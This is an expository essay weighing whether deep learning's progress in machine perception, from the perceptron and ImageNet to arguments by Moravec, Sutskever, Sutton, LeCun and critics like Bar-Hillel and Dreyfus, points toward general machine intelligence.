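# Whether progress in deep learning perception leads to general machine intelligence

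## What deep learning achieved in perception and what is in dispute

Deep learning is a way of making a computer program by training it on data instead of writing out its rules. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected computing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. From 2012 on, these networks improved quickly at perception tasks, which turn raw sensory input such as pixels or sound into a description such as a label or a transcript.

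Many people took this as evidence that general machine intelligence was on the way. Others replied that perception is a different kind of problem from thought, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. Sociologists of expertise added that human intelligence belongs to societies and cannot develop in a machine outside them. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know how the networks learn, how good they became at seeing, and what each side infers from that.

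### How a network learns to label a picture

MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) explains training with a program that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. A black-and-white picture 100 pixels wide and 100 tall has 10,000 brightness values, one for each unit in the bottom layer. Those units connect to a few thousand units above them, and these to a few thousand more, up to a top layer of two units, "hot dog" and "not hot dog". Each unit multiplies the values that reach it by the weights on the connections, adds them up, and passes a result upwards.

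The weights start out random, so the first guess is worthless. Suppose the picture shows a piano, and the "hot dog" unit comes out at 0.8 when it should be at 0. A procedure called backpropagation works down from the top layer and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Suppose one weight is 0.9, on a connection from a unit whose value is 0.5. If the error measure is half the square of the miss, its slope with respect to this weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The procedure moves the weight against the slope by a small fraction of it. If that fraction is a tenth, the weight drops from 0.9 to 0.86. The procedure corrects all the other weights in the same way, then repeats this with the next picture. After millions of pictures the network is right most of the time, though nobody has written a rule for recognizing buns or sausages. The bottom layers tend to respond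 to edges, the layers above them to corners and shapes, and some units near the top to things like an open bun.

In this example people supply the right answers by labelling each picture, and the network learns to reproduce their judgements. Labels cost money, and Yuille and Liu (2019) complained in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* that the need for them draws vision researchers towards tasks that are easy to annotate and away from important ones.

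Networks can also be trained without labels, by taking the right answers from the data. The usual method is to hide part of the data and have the network predict it. MIT Technology Review describes a related method that gives every word in Wikipedia a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until words that occur near one another have similar numbers. Words with similar meanings then end up with similar numbers too. Subtracting the numbers for "France" from those for "Paris" and adding those for "Italy" gives a result close to the numbers for "Rome", although no one programmed the network with facts about capitals. This kind of training still depends on people, because they wrote the Wikipedia text.

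### The ImageNet contest

The best-known measure of progress in machine vision was an annual contest that began in 2010. It used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web, and gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog. Entrants' programs then labelled new images. Each program could give five labels per image, and the top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five was correct.

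*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports the results of the challenge's first five years, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives the later ones.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe, hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
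| 2012 | AlexNet, deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, several deep networks averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, deep neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, deep neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, deep neural network | 2.25% |

The breakthrough came in 2012, when AlexNet, entered by a University of Toronto team called SuperVision, cut the error in the ImageNet classification contest by more than nine percentage points. The previous year's winner had cut it by between two and three. The error rate usually quoted for AlexNet, 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2%, is for a version that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. By 2013 the vast majority of entrants had switched to deep networks. The organisers retired the classification task after 2017.

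AlexNet's ingredients were mostly old, and backpropagation had been well known since 1986. The main change, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), was the greater supply of labelled data and computing power. The network had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards of the kind sold for computer games. Its lower layers were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This builds in the assumption that a pattern useful in one part of an image will be useful in another. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call such assumptions about images "strong and mostly correct". They bear on how much of the network's success came from learning in general and how much from a design that suits pictures.

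The usual figure for human error on the same task, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 from the contest's test set, choosing from a list of 1,000 categories with 13 sample pictures beside each. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 was 6.8%. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. On the 204 images that both people labelled, they were both wrong in 2.4% of cases.

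In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human annotator's 5.1%. The gap of 0.16 points on 1,500 pictures amounts to two or three pictures, which could easily be due to chance, and the paper itself warns that the result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Later winners beat the human score beyond dispute, but it is less clear what the score measures. GoogLeNet and the annotator had similar error rates but made rather different mistakes. Some 37% of the annotator's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and another 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had much less trouble with breeds, but it had difficulty with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and toys, sketches and statues,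 which hardly ever troubled the annotator.

### From pictures to text

The argument today centres on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network trained in two stages. In the first, it processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts, at each point, the next word or piece of a word. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and backpropagation adjusts the weights after each error much as it does in the hot dog program. The resulting network can continue a passage plausibly but is not yet much use as an assistant. In the second stage, developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using example answers, people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many LLMs now process pictures and sound as well.

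### An older leap from seeing to thinking

The idea that a machine that can see will soon think is much older than deep learning. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed and was simulating on an IBM 704 computer. The wire story, reprinted in Sejnowski (2020), *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, said the Navy expected the machine one day to walk, talk, see, write, copy itself and even "be conscious of its existence". It had only learned to tell left from right, in fifty attempts. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* describes the set-up. A scanner with a 20 by 20 grid of photocells turned a white card with a black dot on it into 400 pixels, each black or white. The computer kept one weight per pixel, and the operators told it whether the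 dot was on the left or the right. This task requires little more than positive weights for one half of the card and negative weights for the other.

Rosenblatt later blamed the newspapers, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" in the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1961). He insisted that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain and that pattern-recognising machines were a side issue. But the Office of Naval Research and Rosenblatt himself had contributed to the coverage with their own claims. The Office's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) announced a proven system that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that operators gave it the answers. Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron in his own laboratory's magazine as a machine that "senses, recognizes,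 remembers, and responds like the human mind".

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that networks with just an input and an output layer can compute only very basic functions, and most researchers gave up on the approach. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) uses the 1958 story as an early example of a pattern of overpromising in artificial intelligence. The story is a fair warning that people readily extend a result in perception to the whole of the mind, but it is weaker evidence about today's networks, because the 1969 proof does not cover networks with many layers, which researchers later learned to train with backpropagation.

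### What people mean by general intelligence

In this dispute, general intelligence means the ability to handle a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, with the same mental resources. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. A machine that has it is usually called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, one of the paper's co-authors at Google DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. It also acknowledges that there is still no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.

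The definitions share a rough core but differ beyond it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. OpenAI asks for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist François Chollet looks instead at how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it started with. His criterion is very different from the other two, because a machine that can already do many jobs might still be slow to learn a new one.

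Some researchers reject the standard altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is not general either, because people are good at what evolution needed them to be good at and blind to the rest. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the best chess player in history, plays poorly compared with an ordinary computer program. Yann LeCun, who did much to make neural networks work for vision, is a co-author. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He says a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, and so can handle only a small fraction of the possible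 problems.

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that machines had already reached that level. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, their standard requires breadth across many domains and real depth within them, but not perfection, a body or a human-like way of working. They hold that if individual people count as generally intelligent by this standard, so do current LLMs.

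One group denies that even human beings have general intelligence while another attributes it to software, yet they hardly disagree about what the software can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that this is because general intelligence is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, a term like "art" or "democracy" that both describes and praises something, so that no amount of evidence brings its users to agree. That seems right about the term, but part of the dispute is still factual, because tests can answer narrower questions, such as whether a system can handle a problem unlike any in its training data.

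### Three claims in one

The claim that progress in perception leads to general intelligence is also ambiguous. It can mean at least three things, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

The claim about tasks is that rising scores on perception tasks are themselves steps towards general intelligence. The fall in the ImageNet error rate from 25.8% to 2.25% would then count as progress towards it. This assumes that narrow and general AI lie on one continuum. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) records that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls this assumption the first of several fallacies about AI. An older name for it is the first-step fallacy. The claim is also weaker if networks get their scores by shortcut learning, which means relying on cues that merely happen to go with the right answer in the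 data.

The claim about method is that the kind of training that worked for perception will also work for the other abilities. Krizhevsky and colleagues come close to making this claim when they credit their success to "a powerful general-purpose learning procedure" and conclude that, with enough data and computation, learning beats programming. They limit this conclusion to complicated tasks that require combining many noisy cues, and part of the dispute is whether reasoning is such a task. The claim about method can be true even if the claim about tasks is false. An ImageNet classifier cannot answer a question or plan a journey, and lowering its error rate would not enable it to. But the procedure that trained it might train something that can, which is why the record of LLMs matters so much to the dispute.

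The more modest claim, about ingredients, is that general intelligence needs perception, so progress in perception is progress on a necessary part. Burnell and colleagues list perception among ten faculties and expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some things that most people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues give vision and hearing a tenth of the total score each, so perfect sight and hearing would earn a machine only a fifth of the points. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, earned nothing for vision or hearing on their scale and still reached 27% overall, mostly through knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. This suggests that the parts can develop separately, at least up to a point.

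Those who expect progress in perception to lead to general intelligence argue mainly from the method. This method learned to see from examples where decades of hand-written rules had failed, so they think it should be able to learn the other abilities that general intelligence requires. Their critics in computer science, psychology and philosophy answer that recognising patterns is a different kind of problem from reasoning, understanding causes or coping with the unfamiliar, so success at it predicts little about success at the others. Harry Collins and other sociologists of expertise hold that human intelligence belongs to groups, and that a machine cannot learn or understand as people do without socialisation, the process of coming to know what a group knows by living and talking among its members.

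## The case that success in perception points to general intelligence

Scientists understand perception better than they understand thought, so the arguments for optimism usually start with vision and extrapolate. They extrapolate from the retina to the whole brain, or from what people perceive in a glance to what they can work out in an hour of reasoning. The extrapolation is the step most open to doubt in each argument.

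### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to match a person. Robot vision programs already did something similar to what the retina does, so Moravec could work out how much computing it takes to do the job of a known amount of nerve tissue. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) measures computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

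The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, for the whole brain.

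Moravec offers two checks on this figure. The first is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which processed chess moves with the power of a 3-million-MIPS machine. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain, and Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction independently, so the agreement is weak evidence. The second check is memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio that computers have had throughout their history, but one byte per synapse is also an assumption.

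The multiplication is valid only if a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, detecting edges and movement is all that matters in what the retina does, and programs as efficient as those for detecting edges can do the rest of the brain's work. Moravec acknowledges that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

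The answer also depends heavily on how one compares the sizes of the retina and the brain. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes a version in which Moravec compares the brain's weight with the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina. Another comparison uses neuron counts, which the 1998 article puts at 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain.

| What is compared | Brain ÷ retina | Computing needed for the brain |
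|---|---|---|
| Volume | 100,000 | 100 million MIPS |
| Weight, counting only the retina's circuitry | 75,000 | 75 million MIPS |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 1 million MIPS |

By the figure on the last line, the best supercomputers of 1998, which Moravec credited with a few million MIPS, were already more powerful than a human brain. Moravec had once scaled by neurons too, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* gives that earlier estimate as 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of his later figure.

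An error of ten or a hundred times would matter less than it seems, because computing power was doubling every year or two. Moravec predicted that cheap machines with the power of a brain would appear in the 2020s, and this has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000, performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. But a mind also needs software, and the argument is weakest there, because Moravec could measure working programs for the retina's task but had none to measure for planning or conversation.

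Moravec expected the software to follow because robot vision had improved with computing power. A program could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100. Learning also became more useful as power increased, because programs came to have more adjustable numbers than a programmer could set by hand. Programs for reading print used hand-made detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but learned the whole task from examples at over 100. Still, in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines with 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, long after the hardware became affordable. The retina calculation removes one objection to the claim about method, that no computer could be big enough to learn everything a brain does, but it does not establish that claim or the claims about tasks and ingredients.

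### What a person can do in a tenth of a second

In January 2015, Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers who created AlexNet and later a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an argument specific to deep networks in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, so if a person can solve a problem in a tenth of a second, the neurons involved have time to fire only about ten times in sequence. Huge numbers of them may fire in parallel, but the chain from input to answer is at most about ten steps long. Each layer of an artificial network is also one step of many simple calculations done in parallel. Sutskever concludes that a large network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

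People recognise objects and faces in a fraction of a second. A neural network that does the same need not be impossibly large, since the brain does it with a finite number of neurons. Sutskever adds that if even one person has learned to perform a highly complex task that quickly, that is strong evidence that a large network could do it too.

The argument has a better record than most of its kind because it came before the success it explains. Sutskever told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that he had seen the idea in a paper from the early 1980s and that it motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky on AlexNet. Guerzhoy (2016) taught it to students as "The Deep Learning Hypothesis" in *Overview*, course slides based on Sutskever's.

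One objection is that real neurons may do much more than artificial ones. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the argument extraordinarily dubious because it treats the two as equivalent. Sutskever had conceded in 2015 that the comparison was "not scientific fact" and that real neurons might be more or less powerful. The objection weakens the estimate of ten layers more than the underlying idea. If one firing of a real neuron computes as much as several artificial layers, the network has to be several times deeper, but engineers have built networks with far more than ten layers.

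The harder problem is that the argument shows only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them. In Sutskever's own experiments, training sometimes failed to do so on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or an even number of ones. It succeeded with strings of 25 and 29 digits but never with 31, although a network of modest size can represent the solution. He thinks that networks first learn the most obvious correlations in the data and build up from there to subtler ones. Parity gives them nothing to start from, because no single digit carries any information about the answer, whereas a patch of fur or a wheel already narrows down what a photograph shows. If he is right, perception is close to the ideal case for deep learning, and its success there may not extend to problems where partial clues are scarce.

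Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and then led AI at the Chinese company Baidu, offered business readers a weaker version. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that AI could probably take over, at once or before long, any mental task that a typical person gets done in under a second. His rule allows ten times as long as Sutskever's version, but it is a rule of thumb about products and depends on having many examples of inputs paired with the right outputs. Ng did not think this kind of automation led to general intelligence. He wrote that human intelligence does much more than turn an input into a quick response, and that there was "still no clear path" to higher levels of intelligence.

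Extending the case from a glance to slow thought requires a further argument. If a neuron fires 100 times per second, an hour's work on a problem allows a chain of 360,000 steps, and no one would build a network with that many layers. The obvious alternative is to run a smaller network repeatedly and store intermediate results. In 2015, Sutskever told Beyer that models able to do more steps in sequence should be more successful, and pointed to attention, a mechanism that lets a network choose which part of its input to use at each step. But a longer chain is harder to train, because hardly anyone can write down the right answer for every step of an hour's thinking the way people can label a photograph.

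Sutskever himself distinguishes intuition from reasoning. In a 2024 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he said that deep learning had so far reproduced human intuition, the processing people do in a tenth of a second. He described reasoning as something further, of which there were early signs. The fraction-of-a-second argument therefore supports the claim about method for perception and other quick judgements, but the rest of thought requires other evidence. Sutskever had offered some from other applications in 2015, when he told Simonite in *Ilya Sutskever, 29* that the approach behind image recognition also gave very good results in translation, because deep learning "doesn't make any assumptions about the nature of problems". That overstates the case for vision, since AlexNet's convolutional layers build in assumptions about images.

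### One algorithm for the whole cortex

If the brain used the same mechanism for seeing and thinking, progress in machine perception might carry over to general intelligence. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has different areas for sight, sound, touch, movement, language and planning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that these areas all perform the same basic operation. *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes a summary of Mountcastle's reasoning by the inventor and writer Jeff Hawkins. The areas for hearing, touch, muscle control and language look remarkably alike, so perhaps they do the same thing and differ only in what they are connected to. If so, a researcher who worked out how the visual cortex learns would also know how the other areas learn.

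Hawkins credits Mountcastle with the idea of a "common algorithm", but The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle wrote only of similar processing in the columns of cells that make up the cortex. Two areas of the cortex can process signals in a similar way and still compute different things, just as two different programs can run on the same kind of chip.

The most striking evidence for a common algorithm comes from ferrets, whose brains are not fully wired at birth. Experimenters cut off the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, the relay through which sound reaches the cortex, in newborn animals. Nerve fibres from the eye grew into it instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual signals. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns at different angles to four of these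 ferrets as adults and imaged the response. Cells in the auditory cortex responded most strongly to stripes at particular angles, and were as selective as cells in a normal visual cortex. Cells tuned to the same angle lay together in patches. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the patterns.

The rewired auditory cortex only partly resembled visual cortex. In a normal visual cortex, the patches are arranged like pinwheels around points where all the preferred angles meet. Sharma and colleagues found 4.5 such points per square millimetre there, but only 1.1 in the rewired cortex. The long-range connections between its cells were also partway between the visual and auditory patterns. This suggests that input strongly shapes a piece of cortex, but that the tissue itself also influences how it is organized.

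A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could use these signals to see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The experimenters rewired only one side of the brain, so each ferret also had a normal visual pathway. They trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared on the normal side and right when they heard a sound, and then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went left, as they did for lights, although they would have gone right if they had experienced it as a sound.

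Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that when the experimenters later destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost most of their ability to detect the light, but not the sound, so they had been using this cortex to detect the light. Makin and Krakauer still doubt that it had taken on a new function. Detecting a light is a very general operation, and the test did not require the preferences for angles that Sharma and colleagues had found. The ferrets' eyesight through the rewired pathway was also worse than normal, and *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts this as a reason not to count it as the same ability. Most importantly, auditory and visual cortex have much the same basic architecture to begin with. Makin and Krakauer regard it as an open question whether the result would have been the same if the experimenters had sent the visual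 signals to the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and reasoning that lacks this architecture. The ferret researchers themselves concluded only that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one method can serve several senses, but they do not settle the disputed question of whether it also serves thought.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took the idea furthest in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), an interview about the book, he says that the whole neocortex "runs the same algorithm". He divides it into about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each. Each module learns to recognise one pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy. A module at the bottom might recognise a stroke of a letter, and modules above it the letter, then the word, and eventually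 something as abstract as irony. A review on the website Fourmilab explains that this appeals to engineers because a regular hierarchy of nearly identical recognisers looks like something one could build, while copying a brain neuron by neuron seems hopeless.

If all thought is pattern recognition, machines that recognise patterns are already doing a simple kind of thinking. But Kurzweil had made his name with machines that recognise letters and words, and a review in Berfrois notes how closely his theory of mind resembles them. The psychologist Gary Marcus of New York University made the same complaint in the *New Yorker*, accusing Kurzweil of having reverse-engineered his own companies' computer systems instead of the brain (quoted in Mind in Mind's *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'*, 2012). Because of this resemblance, the success of recognition machines cannot count as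 independent support for the theory, though the theory could still be true.

One objection neuroscientists raise to a uniform cortex is that the anatomy is less regular than the theory requires. *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) gives cell counts that range from 44,300 per square millimetre in one area to 78,400 in another. It adds that even a constant density would not show how big the modules are. The figures people had used to argue for constant density would fit columns of 55 cells as well as columns of 220, so they are not specific evidence for Kurzweil's 100-cell modules. In *Mapping the Matrix* (2007), Douglas and Martin describe the repeated circuit as a simplifying hypothesis and say that scientists still know very little about the details of cortical circuits.

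The other objection, about function, comes from Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, who write in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) that forty years of searching had produced no consensus on what the single computation is. They suggest that the cortex may contain many different building blocks. Sensory areas might be rich in circuits for recognising patterns, while the prefrontal cortex might have circuits for holding items in memory, putting steps in order and binding variables (attaching a particular value to a general role, such as "the person who gave the book"). This too is a conjecture, but if it is right, copying what the visual cortex does would yield good vision and leave out much of what reasoning requires.

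The common cortical algorithm would support the claim about method only if deep learning also resembles what the cortex does, and the resemblance is loose. According to MIT Technology Review, backpropagation came out of models of how animals learn by trial and error, not from close study of the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, the third author of AlexNet, sees the resemblance in what brains and networks produce. He holds that a thought is a big pattern of neural activity that can be written as a long list of numbers, just as a network represents an image or a word. If he is right, percepts and thoughts are at least the same sort of object. The claim about method can also hold without a uniform cortex, since one training procedure might produce different circuits in different parts of a network. Harry Collins would reject the whole discussion, because he thinks the brain is the wrong place to look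 for human intelligence.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, argues from the history of AI rather than from a theory of the brain. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claims that over 70 years "general methods that leverage computation" have proved the most effective by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a problem into a program get better results at first, and find this satisfying. But their progress eventually plateaus, and a simpler method that can use more computing overtakes theirs. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the researchers' own understanding of the subject ended up hindering them.

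Vision is one of Sutton's four main cases. Early programs looked for edges, shapes built out of cylinders, or SIFT features, hand-designed descriptions of distinctive spots in an image. Deep networks used none of these and performed much better. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search through moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract as early as the 1970s, and deep learning later took the trend further.

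Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, because the contents of minds, including ideas about space, objects and other agents, are too complicated to write down. This is the most direct support for the claim about method. The ImageNet result matters as one more instance of a pattern that Sutton expects to hold for the rest of intelligence. He does not suggest that labelling pictures is itself a step towards thinking.

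The evidence from vision supports the lesson strongly, but not completely. Sutton grants that modern networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are modest built-in assumptions. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, that found the field's experience fitted the lesson closely. However, more evidence from vision cannot show how far the lesson applies beyond vision. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a repost of the essay, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks across what range of problems computing plus general methods keep winning. He thinks finding the edge of that range might produce a new and different bitter lesson.

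Sutton's own cases suggest where the bitter lesson might stop applying, because all four gave the extra computing something to work on. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as many practice games as needed. Speech and vision had large collections of recordings and photographs that people had labeled with the right answers. Many tasks that take intelligence, such as judging whether a new law will work, have neither a simulator nor labeled answers. The bitter lesson will extend to them only if someone finds a substitute, and predicting text, which needs no labels, was the most promising candidate.

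### Whether intelligence must be built on the senses

Some leading vision researchers think that text will not be enough. Yann LeCun argues that a machine must learn how the world works from sensory data, above all video, before it can reason about it as people do. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he supported this by comparing the data used to train an LLM with what a young child sees. An LLM of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, more than a person could read in 100,000 years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together carry perhaps 20 million bytes per second. That comes to about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, some 50 times as much as the LLM's text.

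Moravec's description of the retina gives the same rate if each of a million fibres per eye sends one byte ten times a second. But the total depends heavily on such assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed one byte per fibre per second and used a larger LLM for the comparison, which made the two quantities about equal, at around 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. On these figures, a child still receives about as much visual data in its first four years as there is in a large part of all the text on the public internet.

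The number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, whereas people write things down because they are worth telling. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, because a network that learns by prediction needs regularities to discover. His reply is fair for learning how objects move and fall, but less convincing for history or algebra, where a person can learn more from a few pages than from years of looking.

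People who are blind from birth are a more serious problem for any argument that rests on vision, because they develop general intelligence without the visual data that LeCun counts. Makin and Krakauer mention blind readers who take in Braille at an average of 7.5 characters per second, which is under ten bytes, compared with the 20 million bytes per second that LeCun estimates for sight. Blind children still hear, touch things and move about, so the broader view that intelligence needs some kind of sensory contact with the world could still be right.

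Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, makes a similar argument from evolution. Her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) describes spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, imagine and act in three-dimensional space, as the scaffolding for the rest of human cognition. Animals saw and moved for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke, and she argues that the link between perceiving and acting drove the evolution of intelligence. But engineers may not have to follow the same order, because LLMs learn from what people have already worked out and written down, which was not available when intelligence evolved.

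LeCun and Li make a strong form of the claim about ingredients, that perception is the foundation of general intelligence and not just one of its parts. This is harder to defend than the modest form, since GPT-4 had made some progress on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues without sight or hearing. LeCun and Li also give past progress less credit than one might expect, given how much both did for machine vision. A network that labels photographs has learned the names people give to objects, but not what happens when someone pushes those objects off a table. Both have founded companies to develop world models, which are networks that learn to represent an environment and predict how it will change. Their argument depends much more on how well these models work than on the ImageNet scores.

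## The case that perception is a different kind of problem

Most critics of the optimistic case accept that deep networks learned to recognise pictures, but deny that much follows from it. Some argue that early success at a task is poor evidence of later progress. Others think recognition differs so much from reasoning that a method could master the first and never achieve the second. A few vision researchers doubt that deep learning can even solve vision. Most of these arguments date from 2017 to 2021, before much of what LLMs can do was known, and some have held up better than others.

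### The first-step fallacy

The oldest objection comes from machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 but later lost faith in the field. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he came to believe that AI researchers kept committing what he called the fallacy of the first step. When a computer can do something for the first time, but only badly, people assume that further development will enable it to do it well, although the distance from doing something badly to doing it well is usually much greater than the distance from not doing it to doing it badly.

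Bar-Hillel had shown the same impatience in 1959, when John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, proposed programs with common sense. In his reply, reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), Bar-Hillel said the proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He found the gap between McCarthy's programme and its one worked example so enormous that he doubted anyone had taken even the first step across it.

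Bar-Hillel's own example of the fallacy was chess, where a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well may play the rest badly. At a conference in October 1967, the day before Bar-Hillel spoke, Seymour Papert announced that a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT already played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted in his talk that he seemed to be wrong. He later played the program at MIT. It followed the textbook and answered within a second or so until the tenth move, when he deliberately made a move that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

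Thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so faster machines and more search did eventually close the long remaining gap in chess. Bar-Hillel's point is that an early result proves little about further progress. It doesn't follow that further progress is impossible.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus redefined Bar-Hillel's term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum towards intelligence, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) makes the same point by saying that nobody should expect to reach the sky by climbing a hill. Continued progress can answer Bar-Hillel's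 objection, which was about distance, since a program that plays openings is at least on the way to playing chess. It does not answer the objection that research is going in the wrong direction, because a monkey that climbs taller trees gets no nearer to building a rocket.

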